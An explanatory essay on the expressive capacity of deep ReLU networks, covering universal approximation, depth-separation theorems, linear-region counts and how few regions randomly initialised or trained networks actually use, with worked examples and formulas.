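# Can the expressive capacity of deep networks explain how well they perform?

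## What does expressive capacity mean, and what would it have to explain?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its architecture (how many units it has and how they connect) determines the form of the function, and the weights determine which function of that form it computes. The expressive capacity, or expressivity, of an architecture is the set of functions it can compute across all settings of its weights. Deep networks, which have many layers of units, can compute an enormous set of functions, and many researchers have suspected that this is why they work so well.

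The earliest machine learning theorists studied which functions simple models can represent, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026). Theorists then studied when a model fitted to a finite sample does well on new cases. More recently they have turned to the training process, because large networks train and generalise better than the classical theories can guarantee. Some of the cleanest theorems in the subject are about capacity, but it is much less clear how much of the networks' performance those theorems explain.

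### A network worked out by hand

A network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias (usually counted among the weights), and passes the sum z through a fixed activation function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes as input only the outputs of the layer before it. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The network's depth is the number of hidden layers, and its width is the number of units in the largest one.

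Münchmeyer (2024), in *Shallow Neural Network*, a lecture that follows Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, starts from a very small case: one input x, three hidden units, one output y, ten weights in all. Here is one setting of the ten:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\quad h_2=\max(0,x-1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x-2),\quad y=h_1-2h_2+2h_3$$

The first unit switches on as x passes 0, the second as x passes 1, and the third as x passes 2. Between those points no unit switches, so the output is a straight line.

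| Input | Units switched on | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | first | x |
| 1 to 2 | first and second | 2 − x |
| above 2 | all three | x − 2 |

The graph is flat, then climbs, falls and climbs again. Each joint comes from one unit. For example, the second unit has output weight −2, so the slope drops by 2 as x passes 1. With one input and one hidden layer, each unit can add at most one joint, so D units give at most D + 1 straight pieces. With two inputs, the points where a unit switches on or off form a line, and three lines in general position cut the plane into seven pieces. In deeper networks, the maximum number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, which is why counting pieces became a popular way to measure capacity.

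There are two ways to count them. A linear region is a connected part of the input space on which the network computes a single affine function (a straight line, a flat plane or the equivalent in more dimensions). An activation region is the set of inputs that switch the same units on and off. Each of the four rows of the table is both a linear region and an activation region, but the two don't always coincide. If the third output weight were 0 instead of 2, the third unit would still switch at x = 2 but the graph would no longer bend there, so there would be four activation regions and three linear ones. If the original y were fed into a further unit, max(0, −1 − y), that unit would never switch on, because y is never negative. The output would be 0 everywhere, and the four activation regions would together form one linear region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly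 Few Activation Patterns*, proved that there are always at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and that for typical weights the two numbers are close.

The first of those changes also shows the difference between a maximum count and a realised count. The three-unit architecture has a maximum of four linear regions whatever its weights are, but the network realises only three when the third output weight is 0.

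Nobody sets the weights of a real network by hand. Training begins with random weights θ and a sample of n examples, each an input with its correct output, and looks for weights that make the training error small. This is the average loss on the sample, where the loss ℓ measures how far the output f(x; θ) is from the correct one:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

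Gradient descent lowers it step by step. At each step it works out how the training error would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\,\nabla\hat R(\theta)$$

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The user cares about the test error, which is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. People estimate it on data kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

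In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) divide the question of why deep learning works into approximation, optimisation and generalisation. The approximation question is whether there is a network that fits the data. The optimisation question is whether gradient descent gets to a good one, although the training error is not shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. The generalisation question is why a good fit to the sample should carry over to new data. Theorems about capacity answer the approximation question.

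### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known answer dates from around 1990. If the activation function is not a polynomial, then for any continuous function g on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output is within ε of g at every point of the region.

Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, gives a short proof for the one-input case. Suppose g is defined between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than M per unit of x. To approximate g within a tolerance ε, we divide the interval into M/ε steps (rounded up), each at most ε/M wide. Across each step, the network outputs the value of g at the step's left end. Within a step, g changes by at most M × ε/M = ε, so the error never exceeds ε. Each step needs one unit that switches from 0 to 1 at the step's left end, with an output weight equal to the height of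 the jump. For M = 2 and ε = 0.01, this takes 200 units. ReLU units can also approximate g this way, using sloping pieces instead of flat ones.

The weights in the proof are calculated from g, which requires knowing g at every step, whereas a learner has only a sample of its values. The theorem therefore gives no method for finding the weights from such a sample, and finding them can be very hard. Sutherland notes that minimising the training error is NP-hard in general (no efficient method is known that works in every case), even for a single ReLU unit with squared loss.

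Universality also doesn't specify how much data is needed. A universal class contains functions that fit any labelling of any finite set of points. Sutherland shows that, for yes-or-no classification, no sample size fixed in advance can therefore guarantee a near-best member of the class for every possible source of data. This result applies to networks of all sizes taken together, not to a single architecture of fixed size, which is not universal.

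Another complaint against the theorem concerns the size of the network. With d inputs, the analogous construction divides the region into small boxes of side δ and needs on the order of (1/δ)^d units. At δ = 0.1, that is 100 units for two inputs and 10^784 for a 28-by-28 greyscale image, which has 784 inputs. Sutherland adds that no proof can avoid this exponential growth if g may be any continuous function. Narrower kinds of target do avoid it. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, call the classical theorems qualitative because they specify no rate, and contrast them with a result of Andrew Barron's. Barron showed that for functions satisfying a condition on their Fourier transform, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of units, so quadrupling the units halves the error however many inputs there are. Likewise, any yes-or-no function of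 binary inputs that a computer can evaluate in T steps has a network of size on the order of T². Size is therefore a weaker complaint than the other two, at least for targets that an efficient program could compute.

Universality is also not unique to neural networks. Sutherland observes that some network closely approximates the next bit of a very clever person's reply to a long message, and that some extremely large decision tree does too. Nobody takes the existence of such a tree as an explanation of how well decision trees perform.

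### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, supply the bookkeeping that puts capacity in its place. Write F for the family of functions an architecture can compute. Four functions matter: the best possible predictor f\*, the best one in the family f\*_F, the member of the family with the lowest training error f_n, and the function f̃_n that the training procedure actually returns. With E(f) for the test error of f, the excess of the returned function over the best possible one splits into

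$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)=\underbrace{E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Bottou and Bousquet average each term over possible training samples. A single sample is enough to see how it works.

Suppose the true function is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the family is the straight lines ax + b. The sample has two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the line that fits them best is y = x. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 with learning rate 0.5 reaches 0.5x + 0.5 after one step and 0.5x + 0.25 after two. Suppose it stops there.

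| Function | Test error | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| the truth, x² | 0 | |
| best line, x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | approximation, 0.0056 |
| best fit to the sample, x | 0.0333 | estimation, 0.0278 |
| line returned, 0.5x + 0.25 | 0.0542 | optimisation, 0.0208 |

Only a tenth of the final error arises because straight lines can't match x² exactly. If we replace the lines with ReLU networks with four hidden units, the approximation error nearly vanishes, since such a network with joints at 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ can follow x² with an error of about 0.00002. But the same family also contains the function 200·max(0, x) − 398·max(0, x − ½), which rises to 100 in the middle of the interval and falls back to 1. It passes through both training points exactly, yet its test error is above 3,000. The richer family contains a very good approximation and a great many terrible ones, and two data points are not enough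 to distinguish them.

According to Bottou and Bousquet, a larger family typically lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. Capacity therefore helps directly with only the first term. The second also depends on the sample, and the classical expectation is that capacity makes it worse. The split that Jiao and colleagues give for neural networks shows where this expectation comes from. They bound the estimation term by twice the largest difference between training and test error for any function in the family, which includes functions like the spike whether or not training would ever produce them.

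The third term, the optimisation error, can be negative for a single sample. For example, the line 0.9x fits the two points less well than x does, but its test error is 0.020 rather than 0.033. A procedure that falls short of the best fit can therefore produce a better predictor, so the path gradient descent takes also matters. Many analyses leave this out. Jiao and colleagues explain that work organised around a class of functions often assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which sets the optimisation error to zero.

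### From existence to gradient descent

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2024), in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability*, a short notebook entry, draws finer distinctions between "the network can express this function" and "the network will learn it". There are eight:

1. The class contains the target function exactly.
2. The class contains functions arbitrarily close to the target.
3. When the target is correct, it is the only function in the class with the lowest expected loss.
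4. No function in the class attains the lowest expected loss, but any sequence of functions whose loss approaches the limit also approaches the target.
5. As data accumulate, the functions with the lowest training error converge on the target.
6. Some algorithm produces estimates that converge on the target.
7. Some tractable algorithm does.
8. Gradient descent, or whichever method nearly everyone uses, does.

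The first two statements are pure mathematics, the next two add probability, the fifth is statistical, and the sixth is the first to involve computation. Universal approximation is the second. Even the eighth concerns a limit, so a network could satisfy it and still perform poorly after a million examples. A network that never reaches the target could also be useful if it settles close by.

Papers that prove new capacity results now often acknowledge that training may not find the networks they prove exist. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks exist whose outputs have any chosen number of holes of each dimension, and adds that gradient descent may not consistently reach them. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) also reports some observations of training. Its theorem constructs weights that make a trainable system carry out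 logical rules exactly, and the constructed system made no errors on programs with up to 504 atomic statements. Gradient descent on the same kind of system seems to reach a different solution. The trained system's accuracy on unfamiliar problems could be substantial, but its weights apparently spread the rules over a shared representation, whereas the constructed weights correspond to the rules one by one. If that reading is right, the existence proof is sound but describes a different solution from the one training finds.

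Hanin and Rolnick describe three nested sets of functions. The outermost contains every function the architecture can express. The middle set contains the functions that gradient descent has a non-vanishing probability of learning. The innermost contains those that a network typically computes at initialisation, when its weights are still random. They stress that these sets are aids to intuition, not formal definitions, and the middle set is especially hard to define precisely. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system: architecture, data, task and learning rule (which includes the random starting weights). The outermost set depends only on the architecture, while the middle one depends on all four. Hanin and Rolnick argue that, by some measures of complexity, the middle set is surprisingly close to the innermost one and far inside the outermost. If they are right,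 a theorem about the outermost set could apply to almost none of the functions that training produces.

### Three claims about capacity

The claim that capacity explains why deep networks work can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

The most modest claim is that capacity is necessary for good performance. This is close to true by definition, because a model's error can't fall below its approximation error. No straight line gets below 0.0056 on the example above, however much data it has and however well it is fitted. But four ReLU units already reduce this minimum to 0.00002, so even a thousand units could barely reduce it further. Whether capacity limits a real network depends on how far this minimum is below the network's actual error.

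A bolder claim is that capacity explains why depth helps. This holds only if some functions need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one, the functions that real tasks require are among these or close to them, and gradient descent finds deep networks that use the advantage. Representation theorems establish only the first of these conditions. Depth might instead help by making training easier, and Hanin and Rolnick suggest that this may matter more than expressivity.

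The third claim is that capacity explains generalisation. But capacity is a property of the whole family, so it cannot explain why two functions in the same family generalise differently. The line y = x and the spike that reaches 100 are both in the four-unit family and both have zero training error, but the line has a test error of 0.033 and the spike's is about 100,000 times larger. Much the same problem arises for large networks, many of which can fit even random labels. Petersen and Zech point out that the classical guarantees, which weaken as the family grows richer relative to the sample, are void for networks with more weights than training examples. Capacity could still matter indirectly, for instance if a larger family changed which of the many fitting functions gradient descent reaches, but that would be a claim about training, and counting what the architecture can represent would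 not be enough to establish it.

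## How much more can a deep network represent than a shallow one?

Some functions need only a few units in a deep network but an enormous number in a shallow one. This is the best-established part of the argument that capacity explains performance. Most of the proofs work by counting linear regions. If a function has a million bends, any ReLU network that computes it must be able to produce a million bends.

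### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit switches on or off at a hyperplane (a point for one input, a line for two, a plane for three). These hyperplanes divide the input space into the linear regions.

Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count the regions for two inputs by adding one line at a time. Suppose the plane already has m lines and a new line crosses each of them at a different point. The m crossing points divide the new line into m + 1 segments, and each segment cuts one existing region in two, so the new line adds m + 1 regions. Starting from the empty plane, which is one region, m lines give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + m). For n units and d inputs, a 1975 theorem of Zaslavsky's gives the maximum:

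$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

With 96 units, the maximum is 97 regions for one input and 4,657 for two. Almost any choice of weights puts the hyperplanes in general position and so reaches this maximum. Deep networks, however, need carefully chosen weights to reach their largest region counts.

### More layers, counted along a line

For deeper networks, the simplest count follows a straight line through the input space. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove a bound that holds for any number of inputs. Along the line, just as with a single input, n₁ first-layer units make at most n₁ + 1 pieces. On each of those pieces, the inputs to the second layer change at a constant rate, so every second-layer unit can break every piece at most once more. The layers therefore multiply:

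$$\text{pieces along a line}\;\le\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}(n_\ell+1)$$

With one input, three layers of 32 units allow up to 33³ = 35,937 pieces, while one layer of 96 units allows at most 97. The deep network also has more weights, 2,209 compared with 289, but a single layer with 2,209 weights would have 736 units and at most 737 pieces, still almost fifty times fewer.

Qi and colleagues also turn the bound around. A network with L hidden layers needs at least L(Q^(1/L) − 1) units to produce Q pieces. For Q = 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰, that works out as follows:

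| Hidden layers | Units needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 124 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few extra layers. But the table gives only minimum sizes and doesn't show that networks this small can produce so many pieces.

### Folding a line twenty times

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, found weights that come close. The building block is a function he calls the mirror map. For inputs between 0 and 1, it is

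$$m(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max\!\left(0,x-\tfrac12\right)$$

It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. It folds the interval at the middle and stretches the result back to full length, so x and 1 − x map to the same point.

Feeding m(x) into a second copy of m gives a function with two peaks and four pieces. As x crosses the first half of the interval, m(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces its entire triangle. As x crosses the second half, m(x) falls from 1 back to 0, and the second copy traces the triangle again. A third copy gives four peaks and eight pieces, and each further copy doubles both numbers.

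Each fold needs only two units. If a and b are the outputs of the two units in one layer, the folded value is 2a − 4b, and the next layer computes max(0, 2a − 4b) and max(0, 2a − 4b − ½). *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2025) gives the weights for this and for lopsided versions of the triangle. Twenty layers of two units, with 121 weights in all, produce 1,048,576 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need 1,048,575 units to produce as many.

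That wouldn't matter much if a shallow network could get close without matching every piece. Telgarsky rules this out with a counting argument. Take n = 2²⁰ evenly spaced points and label them 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The twenty-fold function passes through every label exactly. Now take any function made of t straight pieces, and read its output as label 1 when it is at least ½ and as label 0 otherwise. Such a function can cross the level ½ at most 2t − 1 times, so it splits the line into at most 2t intervals and gives a single label to all the points in each. The proof ignores any mistakes in intervals with only one or two points, which hold at most 4t points between them. In any interval with three or more points, at least a third of the labels are wrong. The error rate is therefore at least

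$$\frac{n-4t}{3n}$$

A network with one layer of 96 units gets at least 33 per cent of the points wrong. A network with three layers of 32 units, which can have up to 35,937 pieces, still gets at least 28 per cent wrong. The folding network, with 40 units, gets none wrong.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result to many other kinds of unit and to boosted decision trees. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to within an average error of 1/64. Because the constants are large, the deep network has fewer than 2^k units only when k is at least 13, and at k = 13 it has 4,402 layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version for ReLU networks in which the deep network's depth grows as the square of the shallow network's depth instead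 of the cube.

### A parabola made of folds

Milkert and colleagues remark that these waves are not particularly useful on their own. Added together, they are. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, used them to build x². Write g_s for the function that folds s times, and define

$$f_m(x)=x-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{g_s(x)}{4^s}$$

The construction starts with f₀(x) = x, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It differs from x² most at the midpoint, by ¼. Subtracting a quarter of the one-peaked triangle removes the error there, and the largest remaining errors are 1/16, at x = ¼ and x = ¾. Subtracting 1/16 of the two-peaked wave removes both. After m steps the function agrees with x² at every multiple of 1/2^m, and the error is at most 1/4^(m+1).

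Jiao and colleagues describe a network for this with m hidden layers and at most five units in each. With ten layers, it has at most 50 units and an error of 0.00000024. The best continuous function with N straight pieces has an error of 1/(8N²), so a network with one hidden layer needs 724 units to match that. With twenty layers, the deep network has at most 100 units, and a network with one hidden layer would need about 741,000 to match it.

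A network that can square numbers can also multiply them, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and so it can compute polynomials. Yarotsky joins local polynomials to approximate any function whose derivatives up to order s are bounded. For d inputs and error ε, this takes on the order of ε^(−d/s) ln(1/ε) units. Because d is in the exponent, depth alone doesn't stop the number of units from growing exponentially with the number of inputs, at least when smoothness is the only thing known about the function.

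### Folding in more dimensions

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) applies the folding idea to networks with several inputs. Its simplest example maps the point (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|), which lays all four quadrants of the plane on top of one another, like folding a sheet of paper twice. Any pattern the later layers compute on the folded plane therefore appears in all four quadrants of the original, mirrored across the axes.

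A group of p ReLU units can fold one coordinate p times. If a layer has n units and there are d inputs, we can give each coordinate ⌊n/d⌋ units (n/d rounded down). The layer then lays ⌊n/d⌋^d cubes on top of one another. Every layer but the last does this, and the last cuts the folded cube with hyperplanes in general position. The maximum count for the whole network is therefore at least

$$\left(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\left\lfloor\frac{n_\ell}{d}\right\rfloor^{d}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n_L}{j}$$

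With one input and three layers of 32 units, this lower bound is 32 × 32 × 33 = 33,792 linear regions, so the upper bound of 35,937 is at most about 6 per cent too high. With two inputs, the lower bound is 34.7 million regions, while a single layer of 96 units can produce at most 4,657.

The advantage is less clear when there are many inputs. If the layers have fewer than twice as many units as there are inputs, ⌊n/d⌋ is at most 1 and the formula shows no gain from depth. Montúfar and colleagues also note that no network with N hidden units can have more than 2^N regions, because each unit is either on or off. By Zaslavsky's formula, a single layer can already reach 2^N if there are at least N inputs. With the 784 inputs of a 28-by-28 image, one layer of 96 units can have 2⁹⁶ regions, and no deeper arrangement of the same 96 units can have more. In such cases, counting regions over the whole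 input space doesn't distinguish deep networks from shallow ones, though counting them along a line still does.

Montúfar and colleagues also note that a small enough change to these weights never reduces the number of regions, so randomly drawn weights have some chance of reaching any achievable count. They concede that this chance may be very small.

The regions are also far from independent. In the twenty-fold network, 121 weights determine a million pieces, nearly all of them copies of one another. Pascanu and colleagues regard this as an advantage. A deep network that could set each piece separately would overfit grossly, they argue, whereas repetition restricts it to functions that look complicated but have a simple underlying structure. Montúfar and colleagues also suggest that this restriction may help deep networks do well on unseen data. If they are right, the benefit comes from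 the repetition, which a count of regions doesn't measure, since a function with a million unrelated pieces has the same count as one with a million copies of the same piece.

### Two hidden layers against one

The folding functions need many layers, but Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that even one extra layer can make an exponential difference. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they found a function and an input distribution for which two hidden layers are far more efficient than one. A network with two hidden layers can compute the function with a width that grows roughly as d^4.75. On inputs from that distribution, any network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d. (They count the output as a layer, so they call these three-layer and two-layer networks.)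 The result holds for practically every activation function in use, however large the shallow network's weights are.

Their function is approximately radial, meaning that it depends only on the distance from the origin. The output of a first-layer unit depends only on the input's position along one direction. A network with one hidden layer is a sum of such functions, as *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) explains, whereas a radial function varies in every direction. A network with two hidden layers can approximate a radial function easily. Its first layer approximates the square of each input coordinate, the squares add up to the squared distance, and its second layer applies the required one-variable function to that sum.

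The proof that one hidden layer can't do this uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves of different directions and frequencies. The waves in a one-directional function all point along a single line through the origin. Accounting for the distribution of inputs thickens each line into a tube. In d dimensions, k tubes cover only about k·e^(−d) of the surface of a large sphere. A radial function spreads its waves evenly over that surface, so if it has enough high-frequency content, the tubes miss nearly all of that content until k is exponentially large in d.

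Eldan and Shamir concluded that depth can be exponentially more valuable than width for standard networks. They thought the practical evidence for depth was already overwhelming and were looking for a formal reason. Their theorem shows that such a reason could exist, but it does not show whether image or speech recognition requires functions like theirs.

### What random weights do to a curve

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) objected in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* that the region-counting results all rely on weights chosen by hand. They saw no evidence that trained networks ever resemble these constructions, so they studied networks with random weights.

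Their measure is trajectory length. Take a curve in the input space, such as an arc passing between two images, and follow it through the network. Each layer turns the curve into another curve, which may be longer and more tangled. Suppose each layer has k units, with weights drawn from a normal distribution of variance σ²/k. Then for a ReLU network the expected length after D layers is at least of the order of

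$$\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k+1}}\right)^{D}\times\text{the original length}$$

The bound depends exponentially on depth and hardly at all on width. It grows with depth only if σ, the scale of the weights, is large enough, and it shrinks with depth when the weights are small.

Length isn't always a good stand-in for the number of pieces, either. In experiments with hard-tanh units, which level off at both ends, Raghu and colleagues found that the number of switches along a curve was proportional to its length. ReLU units don't level off at the top, so a curve can get longer without gaining pieces. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight makes the curve 1,024 times longer after ten layers, but every unit still switches at the same inputs. In *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024) confirm for a wide range of activation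 functions that the average number of pieces along a path through a random network does not grow exponentially with depth.

Raghu and colleagues reasoned that if every layer stretches its input, a small change in an early layer affects the output more than the same change in a late one. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and added noise to one layer at a time. The network was least robust to noise in the early layers. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper, adds that training involves a trade-off between expressivity and stability. More expressivity need not mean better performance, because a network that magnifies every small change in its input would be a poor classifier.

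### Are the hard functions contrived?

The twenty-fold function goes from 0 to 1 when its input changes by less than a millionth. Few real quantities change that sharply, and few instruments could detect it if they did. A pixel in an ordinary image has 256 brightness levels. If we place these at 0, 1/256, 2/256 and so on, the eight-fold function alternates between 0 and 1 from each level to the next. Functions with nine or more folds are 0 at every level, so they oscillate only between values that the pixel can take.

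Telgarsky lists as a weakness of the 2015 result that it covers only a countable family of functions, which is far from approximating functions in general. In the 2016 paper he calls the population of such functions "quite modest", because the deep networks in his theorem themselves fail on most random labellings of even a moderate number of points. The steepness of Eldan and Shamir's function grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, but their proof still needs the function to have substantial high-frequency content.

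Recent surveys differ on how strongly these results support using deep networks. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as solid theoretical justification for deep architectures. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that Telgarsky's theorem doesn't show that practical tasks have this structure or that training will find the compact deep network. The second reading is better, and the same caution applies to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020). That paper proves that deep convolutional networks (the usual design for images) have exponentially more regions per weight than shallow ones and offers this as a hint about why they work better, but the link to performance is a guess.

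Depth also helps with ordinary functions that don't oscillate wildly. Yarotsky proved that for a parabola, or any other smooth function that isn't a straight line or flat plane, a network with a fixed number h of hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2h)) units to reach error ε. Leaving out constants, the bound for an error of one in a million is 1,000 units with one hidden layer, 32 with two and 10 with three. For a function of one variable, then, the advantage of adding layers is small after the second or third unless the task demands extreme accuracy. Tasks with noisy data seldom do, because the approximation error soon becomes negligible compared with the estimation error.

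### The reply from compositionality

A better defence of depth starts from the structure of real tasks. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick made an early version of this argument. They reasoned that the data people care about come from physical processes, which build complicated results out of simple steps, and that a layered network can follow those steps.

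Poggio (2026) makes the idea precise in *A Perspective* by calling a function compositionally sparse if it can be computed in steps that each use at most k values, where k does not grow with the number of inputs. For example, one can multiply 1,000 numbers by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds, and each multiplication uses only two numbers.

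A deep network can need far fewer weights than a shallow one when the target function is composed of steps that each use only a few values. Suppose each step uses k values and has smoothness s. According to Poggio, a deep network whose connections mirror the steps needs a number of weights proportional to ε^(−k/s) to reach an error of ε, while a shallow network with n inputs typically needs a number proportional to ε^(−n/s). For 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, the shallow network needs on the order of 10^1000 weights. If each step uses two values, the deep network needs on the order of 100 weights per step. Compositional structure removes the number of inputs from the exponent, which smoothness alone does not do.

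Poggio argues that real tasks must have this structure if a computer can perform them efficiently, because a program can be unrolled into a circuit of small operations. This is a continuous analogue of the earlier result that a network of size about T² can carry out a computation of T steps. It is a good answer to the objection that only bizarre functions benefit from depth, because if a practical program for recognising faces exists, a deep network of manageable size can do the same job.

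But the class of compositionally sparse functions is so broad that we learn little about a function by knowing it belongs. Telgarsky's twenty-fold function belongs with k = 1 because it repeats one simple step twenty times, yet a tiny error in the first step can grow a million-fold by the last. The sum of 1,000 inputs also belongs, and a network can compute it without a hidden layer. So a compositionally sparse function may be badly behaved, and it may be easy for a shallow network to represent. Poggio also observes that the functions AI models compute must be compositionally sparse because the models run on digital computers. But this is true of both well and badly trained models, so it can't explain the difference between them.

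The larger problem is that proving a compact network exists doesn't show that it can be trained. Poggio suggests that gradient descent benefits because the number of weights is no longer exponential. But even a small network can be very hard to train. Encryption functions, for instance, are efficient to compute but designed to be impossible to learn from examples. Poggio's own result on learnability assumes data that reveal how each step depends on its inputs. He also concedes that finding the sparse structure by gradient descent often takes a dense network with far more weights than the final function needs. In those cases, the network people train is not the compact one in the theorem.

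Poggio proposes a test. If the theory is right, removing most of the weights from the feed-forward layers of a transformer (the design behind today's language models) should cause little loss of accuracy, and the number left per unit should depend on k, not on the layer's width. He cites evidence that some language models can lose up to 99 per cent of their weights without much harm. Heavy pruning would also be possible if large networks simply had more weights than they need, so a stronger test is whether the number left per unit is independent of width. No theorem about representation can settle that, because it depends on which weights training produces.

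## How much of that capacity do trained networks use?

Trained networks use a tiny fraction of their capacity, as measured by the number of linear regions, at least in the small networks where researchers have counted them. The maximum for a ReLU network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units is at least 34.7 million regions. The same network with random weights has about 4,600, roughly as many as a network with a single layer of 96 units, and training usually changes that number by only a small factor.

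Most of the evidence goes back to two 2019 papers by Hanin and Rolnick. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* counted linear regions along lines, and their paper on activation patterns extended the result to planes and higher dimensions.

### Why random weights give few regions

In a network with one input x, each joint in the graph occurs where a unit's weighted sum crosses a threshold set by its bias. A first-layer unit's sum crosses its threshold at most once, but a later unit's sum could cross many times, and the exponential counts depend on these repeated crossings.

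Hanin and Rolnick argue that a unit's weighted sum rarely crosses its threshold many times when the weights are random. Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 and the sum never changes faster than 2 per unit of x. The sum then travels a total distance of at most 2, up and down combined. If the threshold is drawn at random from a range of width 1, the average number of crossings is at most 2, the distance travelled divided by the width of the range. The sum can still oscillate a hundred times, but only in swings so small that most thresholds fall outside them.

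The same argument applies in every layer, as long as the slopes stay moderate and the thresholds stay spread out. Each unit then adds a roughly constant number of pieces, so the average number of pieces along a line grows in proportion to the number of units. For three layers of 32 units, the average is about 96 pieces, while the upper limit is 35,937.

The argument doesn't apply to Telgarsky's folding network because its slopes are enormous. The weighted sum entering its twentieth layer rises or falls by 524,288 per unit of x and crosses the threshold of ½ a total of 524,288 times. The construction is also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, they found far fewer pieces. Each fold works only if the previous layer's output fully crosses the next threshold, so an error in one layer can disrupt the folds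 after it. A small enough change never reduces the count, as Montúfar and colleagues said, but noise of 0.1 is evidently too large here.

Later work supports this conclusion. Petersen and Zech give a simplified proof and plot a shallow random network with 114 pieces and a deep one with 110. Goujon and colleagues bound the expected density of pieces along a path by the product of depth, width and a measure of the activation function's complexity, so adding a layer raises the bound no more than adding the same number of units to the existing layers. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists similar results for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums.

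### The theorem for more inputs

For a network with N units and d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick consider a large enough cube C in the input space and prove that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{activation regions in } C]}{\text{volume of } C}\;\le\;\begin{cases}\dfrac{(TN)^d}{d!} & \text{if } N\ge d\\[2mm] 2^N & \text{if } N\le d\end{cases}$$

The average is over the random weights and biases, and T is a constant. Linear regions never outnumber activation regions, so the bound applies to both. The number of layers doesn't appear in the bound. With two inputs, doubling the number of units multiplies the bound by four, whether the new units make the network wider or deeper.

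The conditions match the two halves of the crossing argument. The weights must have a continuous distribution, and so must the biases, even after the weights are known. A constant, C_grad, limits how large the slope of each unit's weighted sum can be on average. A second constant, C_bias, limits how densely the biases can bunch together, and T depends on both constants.

Depth can still enter through C_grad. For standard random starting weights, Hanin and Rolnick bound it by an expression of the form

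$$C_{\text{grad}}\le C\,e^{\,C\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n_L}\right)}$$

where the n's are the layer widths. For three layers of 32 units, the sum in the exponent is about 0.09. For twenty layers of two units it is 10, so the bound can be enormous. The theorem therefore has little force for an architecture like the folding network's. But according to Hanin and Rolnick, networks in which this sum is large are also numerically unstable, so training them is difficult in any case.

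The figure of 4,600 comes from a further, less rigorous argument, because the theorem gives only an upper bound and doesn't specify T. With standard starting weights, the slopes have the same spread in every layer, so a unit in the third layer should cut about as many regions as one in the first. The total should then match that of a single layer with the same number of units, which is about N^d/d! when N is much larger than d. For 96 units and two inputs, this is 96²/2 = 4,608, close to Zaslavsky's exact 4,657 for one layer. The networks in the experiments started near 4,608.

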